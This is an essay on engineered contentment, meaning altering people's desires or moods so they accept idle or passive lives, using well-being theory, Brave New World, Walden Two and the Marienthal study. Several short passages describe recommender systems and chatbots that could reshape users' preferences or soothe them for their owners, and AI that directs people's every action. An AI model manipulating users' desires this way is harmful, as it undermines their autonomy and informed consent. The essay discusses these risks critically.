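# Engineered contentment: AI, changed desires and the acceptance of passive lives

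## Contentment, preferences and the ways to change them

Engineered contentment is contentment produced by altering people's desires or moods so that they accept conditions they would otherwise have rejected. A government, a company or a doctor may produce it, or a computer system may do so as a side effect of optimising for something else. The idea is older than computers and has interested novelists, economists and philosophers. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes it relevant again because it may remove the need for much human work, and so leave many people with lives they did not choose. AI systems also talk with very many people every day, which gives whoever controls the systems an opportunity to change what those people want.

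A hypothetical carpenter of fifty-five has built staircases and kitchens all his working life. Machines now build them as well as he does and far more cheaply, and his customers have gone. The state pays him enough to live on, but he still gets up at six, has nothing to do, and minds it. Someone who wants to help could give him a workshop, with tools, timber and perhaps a few customers who like handmade things. They could instead give him a drug that lifts his mood, or a taste for watching television so strong that he would rather do that than build anything. A year later he may be content in any of these cases, and it is hard to say whether it matters which.

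### Preference, value, mood and contentment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that a particular person or group ranks one thing above another. A desire, by contrast, is for a single thing. The carpenter desires a staircase to build, and he prefers building to watching television.

It is harder for anyone else to find out his preferences. One way is to watch what he chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists have not followed him. Another way is to ask him, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people do not always answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. Choices can mislead too. If the carpenter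 watches television for six hours a day after his trade disappears, this shows only that he prefers it to the other available options, which no longer include his old work. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, where a person is disposed to go and get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Much television watching probably involves only the behavioural kind of wanting.

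A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many situations, and it lies deeper than any single preference. The carpenter may think that a joint is worth cutting properly even where nobody will see it. He can switch from oak to ash without giving that up. If he did give it up, a great many of his preferences would shift as well. People also have preferences about their own preferences, and about how those preferences come to change. He might not mind if a friend got him interested in old films, and mind very much if a hypnotist did it. (Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence of this kind manipulative.)

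A mood is a state of feeling that lasts for hours or days and affects how a person experiences everything, without being about any one thing. A drug can improve someone's mood without changing their preferences. Contentment is satisfaction with one's life as it is, without a strong wish that it were different. Good moods help, but contentment also involves a judgement about one's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, researchers usually understand happiness in a similar way, as contentment or "life-satisfaction", and measure it by self-reports or daily questionnaires. These answers show how content someone is but not how he became so, and the carpenter could tick "very satisfied" after the workshop, the drug or the television.

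### Changing the conditions, the mood or the desires

A discontented person lacks something he wants. The workshop changes what the carpenter has, the taste for television changes what he wants, and the drug takes away his distress without changing either.

In practice these are hard to separate. A man with a workshop is likely to be in a better mood, and a man whose mood improves may go and find a workshop. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour and preference also cause each other, because people come to like what they do. A carpenter who watches television only because there is nothing else to do may therefore come to like it, though nobody planned this. The same paper describes a similar loop in recommender systems, the programs that pick what a user of an online platform sees next. The platform's owner wants clicks and viewing time, so the program steers users towards both, and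 over time their tastes may change to match. Experiments are needed to find out whether chatbots have effects of this kind.

The workshop is all the carpenter needs if he only wanted to build stairs, but it may also fail, because he may have wanted to build stairs that somebody needed. In that case, a workshop without customers gives him a hobby, and he may well notice the difference. This is part of what makes the other two methods tempting, since it could be much easier to change the carpenter than to find a use for him.

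*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper, imagines an extreme change of desires, in which a minor brain operation makes a person want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates him any more, but he also loses any motive to act and slides into "a pitiable lethargy". Most readers will feel that he should not have the operation, but it is hard to say why, because desires change all the time and usually no one objects, as when children stop wanting to be astronauts. Clearly not every change of desire is a loss, but some are more troubling, such as adaptive preferences, which have shrunk or shifted to fit a person's limited options.

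The paper describes a choice between two standards for judging a change in someone's desires. If we judge it by the desires he had before, almost every change looks like a mistake, since someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. By that standard, we should all have kept the desires we had at five. If we judge it by the desires he has afterwards, the best new desires are the ones that are easiest to satisfy, and the easiest of all are desires for what is already the case, which would justify the operation. The carpenter would be appalled beforehand at the thought of loving television, but grateful afterwards.

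The paper also rejects, for good reasons, the middle course of allowing only changes that make a person's desires more coherent. Growing up is not irrational, yet an adult's desires are hardly just a more coherent version of a small child's. And a person with no desires at all would count as perfectly coherent, because there would be nothing to conflict.

### Three theories of what is good for him

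Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful as a means or what is morally good. They usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

A hedonist holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. So a hedonist will first ask how pleasant the carpenter's days are, counting pains such as sore knees against the workshop. On Bentham's measure, the drug is as good for him as the workshop if it yields the same balance of pleasure over pain, and better if it yields a greater one.

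The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with an oyster. Imagine a choice between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster that feels some faint pleasure and can go on for as long as you like. If only amounts count, there must be some length at which the oyster's life is better, and many people say they would choose the human life at any length. John Stuart Mill's answer was that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the people to rank them are those who have known both kinds. This runs into trouble with the carpenter. After the change he has known both carpentry and devoted television watching, and he ranks television higher, but his ranking is exactly what somebody has tampered with. (The best-known objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's experience machine, concerns whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel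 from the inside.)

A desire theorist holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants, whether or not he feels anything when he gets it. On this view the workshop is good for the carpenter. The drug does little for him, since he still wants to build staircases for people and still cannot, though it does give him relief if he wanted relief. Television is the awkward case because he now wants to watch it and does, so the simplest form of the theory implies that his life is going very well.

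Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug makes this hard to accept. You can start taking a drug that will give you, every morning, a very strong desire for more of it. The drug brings no pleasure, going without it brings severe suffering, and it is free and always available. If each satisfied desire adds to your well-being, you have reason to start, but few people think you do. Desire theorists have answered by giving priority to "global" desires, which are about the shape of one's life as a whole. Most of us would rather not be addicts, and the carpenter would rather not have spent thirty years watching television. But that answer only helps if the treatment left his global desires unchanged, and a thorough treatment would change those too.

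Another repair is to count only the desires a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts. This works well for someone raised in a monastery who stays because he has no idea what a gardener's life is like, but it helps much less with the carpenter, who remembers what carpentry is like. Even if he knew every fact about his situation, he might still prefer to watch television. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed and wants above all to count blades of grass raises the same difficulty. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her.

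*The Desire Machine* proposes weighting each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object deserves to be wanted. Well-being is then the weighted sum. To use invented numbers, if the carpenter exchanges two satisfied desires for good work, each weighted 0.9, for ten satisfied desires for television, each weighted 0.1, his well-being falls from 1.8 to 1, although he gets what he wants far more often. The paper admits as a drawback that this requires a standard of what is worth wanting that does not come from the person's actual desires. The standard can still vary from one creature to another (dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want), but someone has to say what the carpenter's weights are, and he may not agree.

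An objective list theorist accepts such a standard openly, holding that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if they are neither pleasures nor satisfied desires. Some theorists explain the list by human nature, saying that a life is better the more it develops characteristically human abilities. On an objective list view, we would first ask what the carpenter's days contain. The workshop offers him skill and achievement, and company if customers visit. The drug provides none of the listed goods directly, though it may help him get out to see his friends. Television might add some knowledge, depending on what he watches.

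A common complaint about objective-list theories is that they are élitist, because they count some things as good for people whether or not people like them. A theorist can soften this by saying that the items on the list benefit a person only when he also enjoys or wants them. The list can also include autonomy, meaning that a person makes informed decisions about his own life. And someone can think the workshop is far better for the carpenter than the television and still think the choice is his, because a view about what is good for him does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

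Many social scientists work with a simpler idea, that a person is doing well if he is satisfied with his life. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticizes the usual threefold division for leaving out such theories, which define well-being as a person's satisfaction with, or endorsement of, his own life. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the global desire theory. If that is right, they share its weakness, since any treatment that makes the carpenter satisfied with his life as a whole will make him better off by definition.

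### Idle lives and passive lives

An idle life is a life without work or any comparable sustained effort. In a passive life, a person seldom chooses or acts, and other people or machines decide and do most things for him. The two are different, and neither is the same as having no job. A retired woman who organises a food bank has no job, but she is neither idle nor passive. A man who fishes, naps and turns down invitations is idle, but he decides how each day goes. A warehouse worker who spends ten hours a day following instructions from a headset works hard but chooses almost nothing.

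If machines did most of the work, people would not necessarily become passive. The carpenter in his workshop is not passive, because he picks the job, the wood and the hour at which he stops. With the drug, he might or might not be. With the taste for television, it depends on how many other decisions he hands over. He is idle at most if he chooses his programmes, argues about them with his brother and votes, but he is passive if the screen picks the next programme and someone else arranges his meals, his money and where he lives.

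The imagined brain operation illustrates a particular risk of changing desires. People act because they want things to be different, so a treatment that makes them content by removing that want also removes their motive to act, including their motive to object to the next treatment. A hedonist need not regret this if the days are pleasant, but anyone who considers autonomy part of a good life will.

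### When a yes counts

Perhaps the carpenter could agree to the drug, or even to the television. Medical ethics has the fullest account of when agreement is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, consent is valid when a person is competent to decide, has adequate information, and agrees voluntarily.

Competence is the capacity to make the decision in question. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) explains that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults have this capacity for medical decisions. Losing his trade does not take it away from the carpenter.

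The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. A doctor who lies, or who obscures a bad prognosis with Latin terms, has not obtained informed consent. Even honest disclosure may not be enough, because some experiences change a person's core preferences and cannot be fully understood until he has had them. Acquiring a passion for television that displaces a life's work would be one such experience. Some philosophers hold that consent is still valid if the patient had a fair opportunity to understand. Others think it is valid if he knows how little he understands and goes ahead anyway.

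A choice is most clearly involuntary when it is coerced. Philosophers usually define coercion as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than he is now, or ought to be, if he refuses. An official who threatened to stop the carpenter's income unless he took the drug would be coercing him. Bioethicists also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement, though philosophers tend to think this is rarer than bioethicists assume.

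More likely, nobody threatens the carpenter and the drug is the only help available. Some writers hold that agreement is not voluntary when a person has no decent alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the case of a rich, very sick patient whose only cure is a very unpleasant drug. She has no decent alternative either, and it would be absurd to refuse her the cure on that ground. One possible answer is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options. By that test the carpenter can consent, even if the offer comes from the firm whose machines replaced him. This looks too lenient if the firm could have paid for a workshop and chose not to mention it.

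Patients can also change their minds, and they may be unable to waive the right to do so. But this right gives little protection to a patient whose treatment has removed the wish to stop it.

These conditions come from clinics and medical research, where one person asks another to consent to a particular intervention. Hardly anyone expects individual consent for advertising, traffic rules or public health campaigns, although these can affect more people than any surgeon does. The medical rules plainly cover a mood drug for the carpenter, but it is much less clear which rules apply if he acquires a taste for television through a programme schedule, or through months of friendly conversation with a machine.

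## Huxley's Brave New World and the argument from social stability

Whoever offered the carpenter a drug or a passion for television wanted to help him. But a government might want to change him because unhappy people with nothing to do may cause trouble. The best-known version of this idea is in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a world government has made almost everyone content and one of its rulers explains why.

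### How the World State makes people content

The novel takes place in the year 632 "After Ford", counting from the car maker Henry Ford, whom people revere much as Christians revere Christ. Ten Controllers run a World State of two billion people. Women no longer give birth. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and sort them into castes, from the clever Alphas down to the Epsilons, whose intelligence they deliberately stunt. Many lower-caste workers are identical twins, produced in large batches.

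Conditioning then fits each caste to its work and place. Voices repeat slogans to sleeping children. A group of students has heard "every one belongs to every one else" more than sixty-two thousand times, and Huxley remarks that they now find it self-evident.

The Controllers limit dissatisfaction among adults by keeping the time between wanting something and getting it as short as they can. When Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, asks the students whether any of them has ever had to wait long for anything, one boy admits that a girl once kept him waiting nearly four weeks. People spend their spare time on casual sex, "feelies" (films that the audience can feel) and ball games that use elaborate equipment to encourage consumption. The state also teaches them to hate being alone. If anything still upsets them, they take soma, a drug that calms anger and lets them briefly escape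 reality.

The World State changes conditions, moods and desires all at once. It provides security and health, hands out soma, and decides in advance what people will want. Unlike the carpenter, who loved his trade before anyone offered to change him, an Epsilon has no earlier self whose wishes we could consult. The Controllers kept him from ever forming the desires they didn't want him to have. If we say that he would otherwise have rejected his life, we must be talking about the person he could have become if the technicians had left his embryo alone.

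The lower castes lead busy but passive lives, with seven and a half hours of simple work a day. Scott Peller, in *Huxley's Brave New World*, a collection edited by Izzo and Kirkpatrick (2008), stresses that millions of people still do tedious, repetitive jobs so that the upper castes can enjoy themselves.

### Mond's defence and the Savage's reply

Late in the novel, Mond receives three misfits in his study. One of them is John, known as the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. He tells Mond plainly that he does not like civilization.

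Mond's case for stability begins with survival. Earlier in the novel, he tells the students that machines allowed the world's population to double, and that half of those people would starve within three years if the machines stopped. Only steady people can tend the machines, and love, grief or religious terror makes people unsteady. After the Nine Years' War, which was fought with anthrax bombs, people were also willing to accept almost any control in return for a quiet life.

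John asks why the state does not make everybody an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers tried it. In the year 473 they cleared Cyprus and settled it with 22,000 Alphas, who had to run the island themselves. Nobody wanted the low-grade jobs, and those who had them schemed to get better ones. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 deaths the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond says an Alpha would go mad doing an Epsilon's work, which the Epsilon does not feel as a sacrifice.

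A second experiment gave workers more leisure. The state could easily cut lower-caste working hours to three or four a day, and it once did so throughout Ireland. Mond reports that the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. The Controllers therefore leave thousands of labour-saving inventions unused and keep a third of the population on the land, although they could synthesise all their food. Mond says that more leisure would be cruel to the workers.

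Mustapha Mond openly admits that society gives things up for stability. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, and he gave up his own research in physics to become a Controller, because new science might threaten that stability. People who cannot fit in go to islands, where he expects them to meet the most interesting people in the world. An NYU commentary compares his speech to the Grand Inquisitor's tale in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where a churchman tells Christ that freedom is more than most people can bear.

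John answers that pleasure may have degraded these people without their noticing. Mond asks what position they have been degraded from. They are perfect as happy, hard-working consumers, he says, and anyone who finds fault with them is applying the rules of a different game. John quotes Shakespeare to argue that a thing's value does not depend only on somebody wanting it. Their argument is in effect the dispute between desire theories and objective list theories of well-being, and neither man gives the other much reason to change his mind. John then says that he wants God, poetry, real danger and freedom. Mond tells him that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy" and adds the right to syphilis, cancer, hunger and typhoid, and John says that he claims them all.

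John's answer is stirring, but he should not have accepted Mond's list. Curing typhoid changes people's conditions but not their desires, and someone can want the cure without the sleep-teaching. Mond would presumably reply that medicine needs industry and that industry needs contented workers. That reply depends entirely on his two experiments, which are poor evidence even inside the story. The state had already conditioned the Cyprus settlers for Alpha work. The Irish labourers had probably grown up under a similar system, and if it had taught them to fear solitude and expect constant amusement, their trouble with free time may have come from that training.

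In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the book's most serious defect was that the Savage can choose only between "an insane life in Utopia" and a life in a primitive village that is hardly less strange. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles with co-operative politics and a decentralised economy, who use science to serve people instead of fitting people to the science. He also admitted that the Savage often talks more rationally than his upbringing would allow.

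### Why a ruler might prefer contentment to force

In the foreword, Huxley also argues that government by clubs, firing squads and artificial famine is inefficient as well as inhumane, though he adds sourly that nobody much cares about the inhumanity. In a really efficient dictatorship the population would "love their servitude", so the rulers would not have to coerce anyone. The rulers would first have to give people economic security. They would then need better techniques of suggestion, using infant conditioning and drugs, and a science of human differences, so that managers could put everyone in a suitable job. They would also want a more pleasant and less harmful substitute for alcohol and, in the long run, a system of eugenics. Huxley expected atomic energy to disrupt existing ways of life so quickly that governments would centralise power to deal with the confusion.

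In October 1949 Huxley made a similar case in a letter to George Orwell, who had just published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and whom he had once taught French at Eton (Open Culture, 2022). He doubted that rulers could go on governing by brutality indefinitely, and predicted that within a generation they would find infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs "more efficient, as instruments of government, than clubs and prisons" (File 770). That did not happen, and a generation later governments everywhere still relied on prisons. In the foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley had allowed more time, suggesting that something like the World State might arrive within a century, by 2046.

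The argument behind all this can be set out in steps:

1. People who have no role that they value become discontented.
2. Widespread discontent threatens public order, which rulers want to keep.
3. Changing what people want or feel costs less than changing their conditions, and less than holding them down by force.
4. Rulers use the cheapest method that works.
5. Therefore a ruler who is able to change people in this way will do so.

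The assumption that rulers use the cheapest method leaves out law, elections and conscience, any of which might stop a ruler from drugging the population even if doing so would save money.

Mond does not quite believe the argument from stability either. He controls the most thorough conditioning Huxley could imagine, yet he still keeps people busy with jobs that machines could do. Apparently even he finds it easier to provide work than to produce people who can do without it. The World State is therefore a weaker precedent for idle lives than readers sometimes assume. A ruler who wanted people to accept having nothing to do would need some technique beyond Mond's conditioning.

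### Kaczynski, Joy and the post-discontent society

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, supplied that step in the manifesto that the *Washington Post* published in September 1995. Over seventeen years, he had sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology, killing three. In one passage, he supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and that a small elite controls them. Everyone else would then be superfluous. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a soft-hearted one would meet their physical needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby and send anyone who became dissatisfied for "treatment".

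Kaczynski thought life would be so purposeless that this would not be enough. The elite would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, either to remove their need for what he called the power process, roughly the experience of setting a goal and reaching it by one's own effort, or to divert that need into a harmless hobby. He accepted that the engineered people might be happy, but said they would have the status of domestic animals.

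Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Joy (2000) wrote in *Wired* that he was no apologist for Kaczynski but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. That seems right, since a murderer can make a sound argument. But this argument is a forecast without evidence, and it assumes that people's need for effort is too strong for ordinary comforts to satisfy, yet weak enough for engineers to remove.

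Huxley's dictators want order, whereas Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite acts out of kindness and would do so even if the superfluous people were harmless.

Isaac Arthur, who makes videos about the far future, calls the general idea a "post-discontent" society. *Machine Overlords & Post-Discontent Societies* (Arthur, 2021) contrasts it with a post-scarcity society, in which people have plenty. In a post-discontent society, deception or brainwashing prevents people from knowing how they are deprived or oppressed. *The Post-Discontent Society*, an essay based on the video, credits the term to his editor Jerry Guern. It expects such a regime to keep its people comfortable, because hungry, uneducated workers damage complicated machines and nobody needs to frighten people who have no wish to rebel.

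The essay also argues that the arrangement would sustain itself. Contented citizens would report a neighbour who had escaped the conditioning out of concern, as we would call a doctor for someone who is ill. The rulers might be conditioned too and sincerely believe in the system. If this is right, the system would need most of its resources at the start, which supports the claim that changing people takes few resources. However, the essay's main example is a *Star Trek* episode about a planet run by a computer, and a real population might be harder to keep uniform.

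Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a loss of freedom that requires no ruler. His essay "The Adolescence of Technology" appeared on 26 January 2026, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In one of those warnings, Amodei asks whether AI systems might watch everything some people do and tell them what to do and say at every moment. He grants that their lives might go well in a sense, but they would have neither freedom nor pride in what they had achieved. He does not claim that this is likely. It could result from ordinary business incentives and transactions to which people nominally agree, without anyone worrying about public order.

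### Skinner and Pearce in defence of engineering

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour, thought that deliberate conditioning could give people good lives. In his novel *Walden Two* (1948), about a thousand people live in a rural community whose founder, Frazier, designed it by experiment. Training starts early, as it does in *Brave New World*, but much of it teaches children to wait. They get a lollipop in the morning and may eat it in the afternoon only if they have not licked it. Tired and hungry children stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. Frazier uses these small delays to teach the patience that Mond's state makes unnecessary by shortening every delay.

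Adults in Walden Two work about four hours a day and spend much of the rest on music, crafts or study. An hour in the sewers earns more credit than an hour in the flower garden, and the managers adjust the rates until enough people volunteer, so Frazier does not have to breed anyone for the dirty jobs. This is a good answer to Mond's story about Cyprus, because it deals with unpopular work by changing the terms of the work without making the workers less clever.

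Frazier defends the conditioning by saying that something always shapes people, whether parents, priests, advertisers or accident. If well-meaning people refuse to do it deliberately, they leave it to these other influences. The argument has merit, but it does not establish who should be in charge. The members do not elect the Planners who govern them, and Frazier has trained them to be satisfied with the result, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the Planners govern well.

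David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, complains that *Brave New World* has given happiness a bad name. He argues that soma produces shallow pleasure and reconciles people to their lack of freedom, but that well-being requires neither. He would like people to live on "gradients" of well-being. The whole range of their moods would lie far above ours, but their moods would still rise and fall with events, so they would still have reasons to act. He also thinks that fear of soma puts people off medicines that could relieve a great deal of misery now.

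Pearce is surely right that people can be happy without being passive. Cheerful people are often energetic, and depression keeps many people at home. A drug that lifted the carpenter's mood might prompt him to write to his member of parliament about the loss of his trade. But a ruler who cares only about order would choose soma instead, because it makes people passive as well as happy. Pearce can therefore answer anyone who thinks engineered well-being must pacify people, but he has less of an answer to the question of which kind a government would buy.

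### Would rulers bother?

Changing people is probably not cheap, at least once they have grown up. The Controllers start with embryos, and Huxley reckoned in his foreword that a working system of eugenics would take generations of totalitarian control. The World State's new conditioning centre alone cost twelve and a half million dollars, and Mond says that art, religion and most of science were also sacrificed for stability. A government that wants to pacify a carpenter of fifty-five can use only what works on adults, such as drugs, entertainment and persuasion, and it might spend less by giving him a workshop.

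*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, raises a more serious doubt. They argue that states and economies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions lose that reason to look after people and may drift away from human interests, even if every AI does what its owner tells it. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". This argument weakens the prediction that a post-discontent regime would keep its people comfortable because it depends on skilled workers, since machines could do that work instead.

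Like Mond, Duvenaud thinks idle people threaten order, but he expects governments to respond by repressing them. Most citizens now have jobs and cannot spend every day blocking roads. He told Wiblin that if 30 or 40 per cent of them had unlimited free time, a state that let them agitate as effectively as they can today would collapse, so it would restrict their freedom. It would also lose a practical reason to let them move about, since they would no longer have to get to work.

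Technology may determine whether it is cheaper for rulers to control people by force or by soothing them. When Huxley called force inefficient, it took large numbers of guards and informers, whom the rulers had to pay and keep loyal. Machines that watch and police people would make force cheaper, but a company that already runs a popular chatbot would also pay very little extra to have it soothe its users. Nobody knows which cost will fall faster. A government could also combine the two and lock up only the people it failed to soothe, much as Mond sends misfits to islands.

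If machines also did the policing and fighting, idle people might be too weak to threaten anyone. A ruler who cared only about order would then have no reason to spend money on keeping them content or repressing them, and might ignore them. Duvenaud can imagine a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, because keeping them alive costs so little. He worries that land or energy might later run short, and that the acre supporting a family would then look like a waste. He admits that this is one of the less clear parts of his story, and that people might keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

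The argument from stability applies best while people's work is no longer needed but they can still riot, block roads or vote a government out. At other times, someone might still want to keep them content, out of kindness, as Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite does, or because contented customers keep paying. Many people might also ask to be kept content. It is harder to say whether their agreement would count if the government controls the treatment, the information about it and the alternatives.

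Everyone in this debate has so far assumed that people without a role become discontented and that discontented people make trouble. Mond's Irish labourers cannot cope with a four-hour day and Frazier's villagers thrive on one, but Huxley and Skinner invented both outcomes, so neither is evidence of how real people would react. People who lose their work may also become too listless to protest, as researchers found in the early 1930s in an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and a government would have little need to pacify people in that state.

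## Marienthal and what people do when paid work ends

If people settled into a life without work on their own, nobody would have to change their desires first. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, about 1,500 people had depended on one textile mill. The mill and its subsidiary plants had all shut by 1930. When a research centre in Vienna began its survey in the autumn of 1931, three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment insurance, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020). About eighty people still had jobs, some of them winding up the factory. Because nearly everyone lost their work together, we can learn more about a workless society from Marienthal than from one unemployed man in a busy town.

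### How the researchers got in

Paul Lazarsfeld, the psychologist who ran the centre, explains in *An unemployed village* (1932) that his ten psychologists could not come as reporters, because that might have hurt people already in distress. Each of them had to do something useful. They brought some two hundred pieces of clothing from Vienna and visited a hundred families to ask what they needed, which let them see inside the homes. They also ran a sewing class and a medical service, and students of different political convictions joined the village's political groups. If the team suspected a mother of making her family's meals look worse than they were, the doctor would reproach her for ill-treating her children, and she would reveal the truth while defending her housekeeping.

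*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) drew on files about all 478 families, 62 life histories and 80 sheets on which people recorded what they had done each hour of a day. Forty years later, Lazarsfeld admitted in a new foreword that the team had never stated how it chose its samples and had devised its categories by intuition. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) adds that the book's admirers have largely overlooked its political origins. These objections weaken judgements about which families were in despair more than they weaken a count of library loans.

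### Men with nothing to be late for

The men of Marienthal had unlimited free time and did very little with it. Hidden at a window, the researchers watched people walk along the main street around noon. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women. Eighty-eight out of a hundred men wore no watch. On their time sheets, the men could account for getting up, eating and going to bed, but little in between. A 33-year-old man wrote that he went off into the field so that his wife would not ask him what to cook, and that "in the meantime midday comes around". He recorded an hour for a visit to a shop three minutes from his home.

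In the afternoons, 41% of men mainly sat at home, went for walks or stood in the street, and another 16% played cards or chatted at the Workmen's Club. Jahoda and colleagues thought that people plan their time only when they are short of it. A man who can chop wood at any time of day may end the day without having done it. An employed metalworker in Vienna, by contrast, fitted reading a newspaper, time with his children and a party meeting around an eight-hour shift.

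Reading declined as well. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had recently taken over the books of a neighbouring village. The main socialist newspaper lost 60 per cent of its local subscribers between 1927 and 1930, even though the unemployed could buy it at a special rate of four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27 per cent. So people had lost interest in politics as well as saving money, although some may have lost interest before the mill closed, since the count starts in 1927.

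Membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by a third, and the parties' officials agreed that their supporters had become less hostile to one another. The provincial election of 1932 was heated elsewhere in Austria, but the only trouble in Marienthal was a few destroyed posters. This counts against the premise that idleness breeds unrest, although the researchers remarked that unemployment was having the opposite effect in Germany. Political hostility declined, but private spite increased. In 1928 and 1929, villagers sent the authorities nine complaints accusing neighbours of secretly working while on relief. In the next two years they sent 28, of which 21 proved unfounded.

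### Seventy per cent resigned

The researchers sorted families by how they bore their situation. The table gives their estimate of each group's share of the whole village, along with the group's average monthly income. Income is per "consumer unit", a measure of household size that counts a child as less than an adult.

| Attitude | Signs | Share of families | Income (schillings) |
|---|---|---|---|
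| Unbroken | Orderly home, hopes, plans, still looking for work | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | Orderly home, no plans, few wants, some sense of well-being | 70% | 30 |
| In despair | Orderly home, depression, no further attempts to find work | about 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, no effort | about 5% | 19 |

These shares are rough estimates. In his 1932 article, Lazarsfeld classed 39 per cent of the population as broken, which includes both despair and apathy, whereas the book's estimate is 7 per cent. According to the book, the hundred families the team knew best were the ones in greatest need, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

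The link between income and attitude is also less simple than it looks. The researchers used it to predict that families would slide from one group to the next as their relief payments shrank. That is plausible, because a difference of about five schillings a month decided whether a family could buy sugar or had to use saccharine. But the husband in one apathetic family received no relief because he had never worked regularly, so some of his troubles began before the mill closed.

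The resigned families are the most interesting here. They had stopped expecting anything without being drugged or conditioned, and many of them got along. One father of five had given up his newspaper, his radio, his concerts in Vienna and his Saturday evenings at the pub, and he told the visitors, "One can get along like this as well." At the club one evening, the men told tall stories until eleven o'clock, including one about turning a tiger inside out. The first months had been worse. The Theater Club put on only four productions in 1929, when people thought they were about to starve, and ten in 1930. By then, its president said, everybody had got used to it.

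So people do not have to be altered before they will put up with life without work, even on about one schilling a day. But they may not be content with it. Nearly all the women who told the researchers their life stories wished they could go back to the mill, although working there had meant doing the housework late into the night. A government that wanted its people to be glad they had no work would still have had to change how they felt.

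### Money, routine, company and standing

People in Marienthal suffered several losses at once, so we cannot tell from this case alone which one caused the harm. When the mill closed, a family's income fell to about a quarter of what it had been, and people also lost their workmates, their timetable and their trade. On the time sheets, 52 per cent gave their occupation as "unemployed".

The women had lost the same wages as the men, but they still had meals to cook, clothes to mend and children to get to school, and Jahoda and colleagues describe them as "merely unpaid". They kept their sense of time, so poverty alone cannot explain why the men lost theirs. Even so, routine did not satisfy them. A woman of twenty-nine said that the day she returned to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money. She missed company, and said that nobody was really alive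 stuck at home between four walls.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from the effect of income. They studied Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally hold formal jobs and have little to do in the camps. They randomly assigned 745 adults aged 18 to 45 to receive paid work, weekly cash of equal value, or neither. Work raised psychological and social well-being much more than cash did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

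In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that the work mainly benefited men. They also reported that the cash did not improve well-being, although each weekly payment was more than twice people's savings. This is strong evidence that a job can benefit people in ways its wage does not. But the refugees could neither travel freely nor choose an occupation, so almost any activity might have helped them. We can't tell from this experiment how paid work compares with a choir or a football league.

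A second test took place in Marienthal between 2020 and 2024, when the employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to everyone in the municipality, now called Gramatneusiedl, who had been out of work for about a year or more. Most participants joined a social enterprise that carried out projects for the town. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 participants by their characteristics and randomly chose who would start first, to compare people already in the jobs with similar people still waiting.

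The jobs improved people's income and security. They also gave people more structure to their time, activity, social contact, shared purpose and recognition. Marie Jahoda had listed these last five benefits in her later work, building on what she had seen in the village. The gains largely lasted into later years. Much as the workshop would for the carpenter, the jobs changed people's circumstances but not how patient, trusting, generous or willing to take risks they were.

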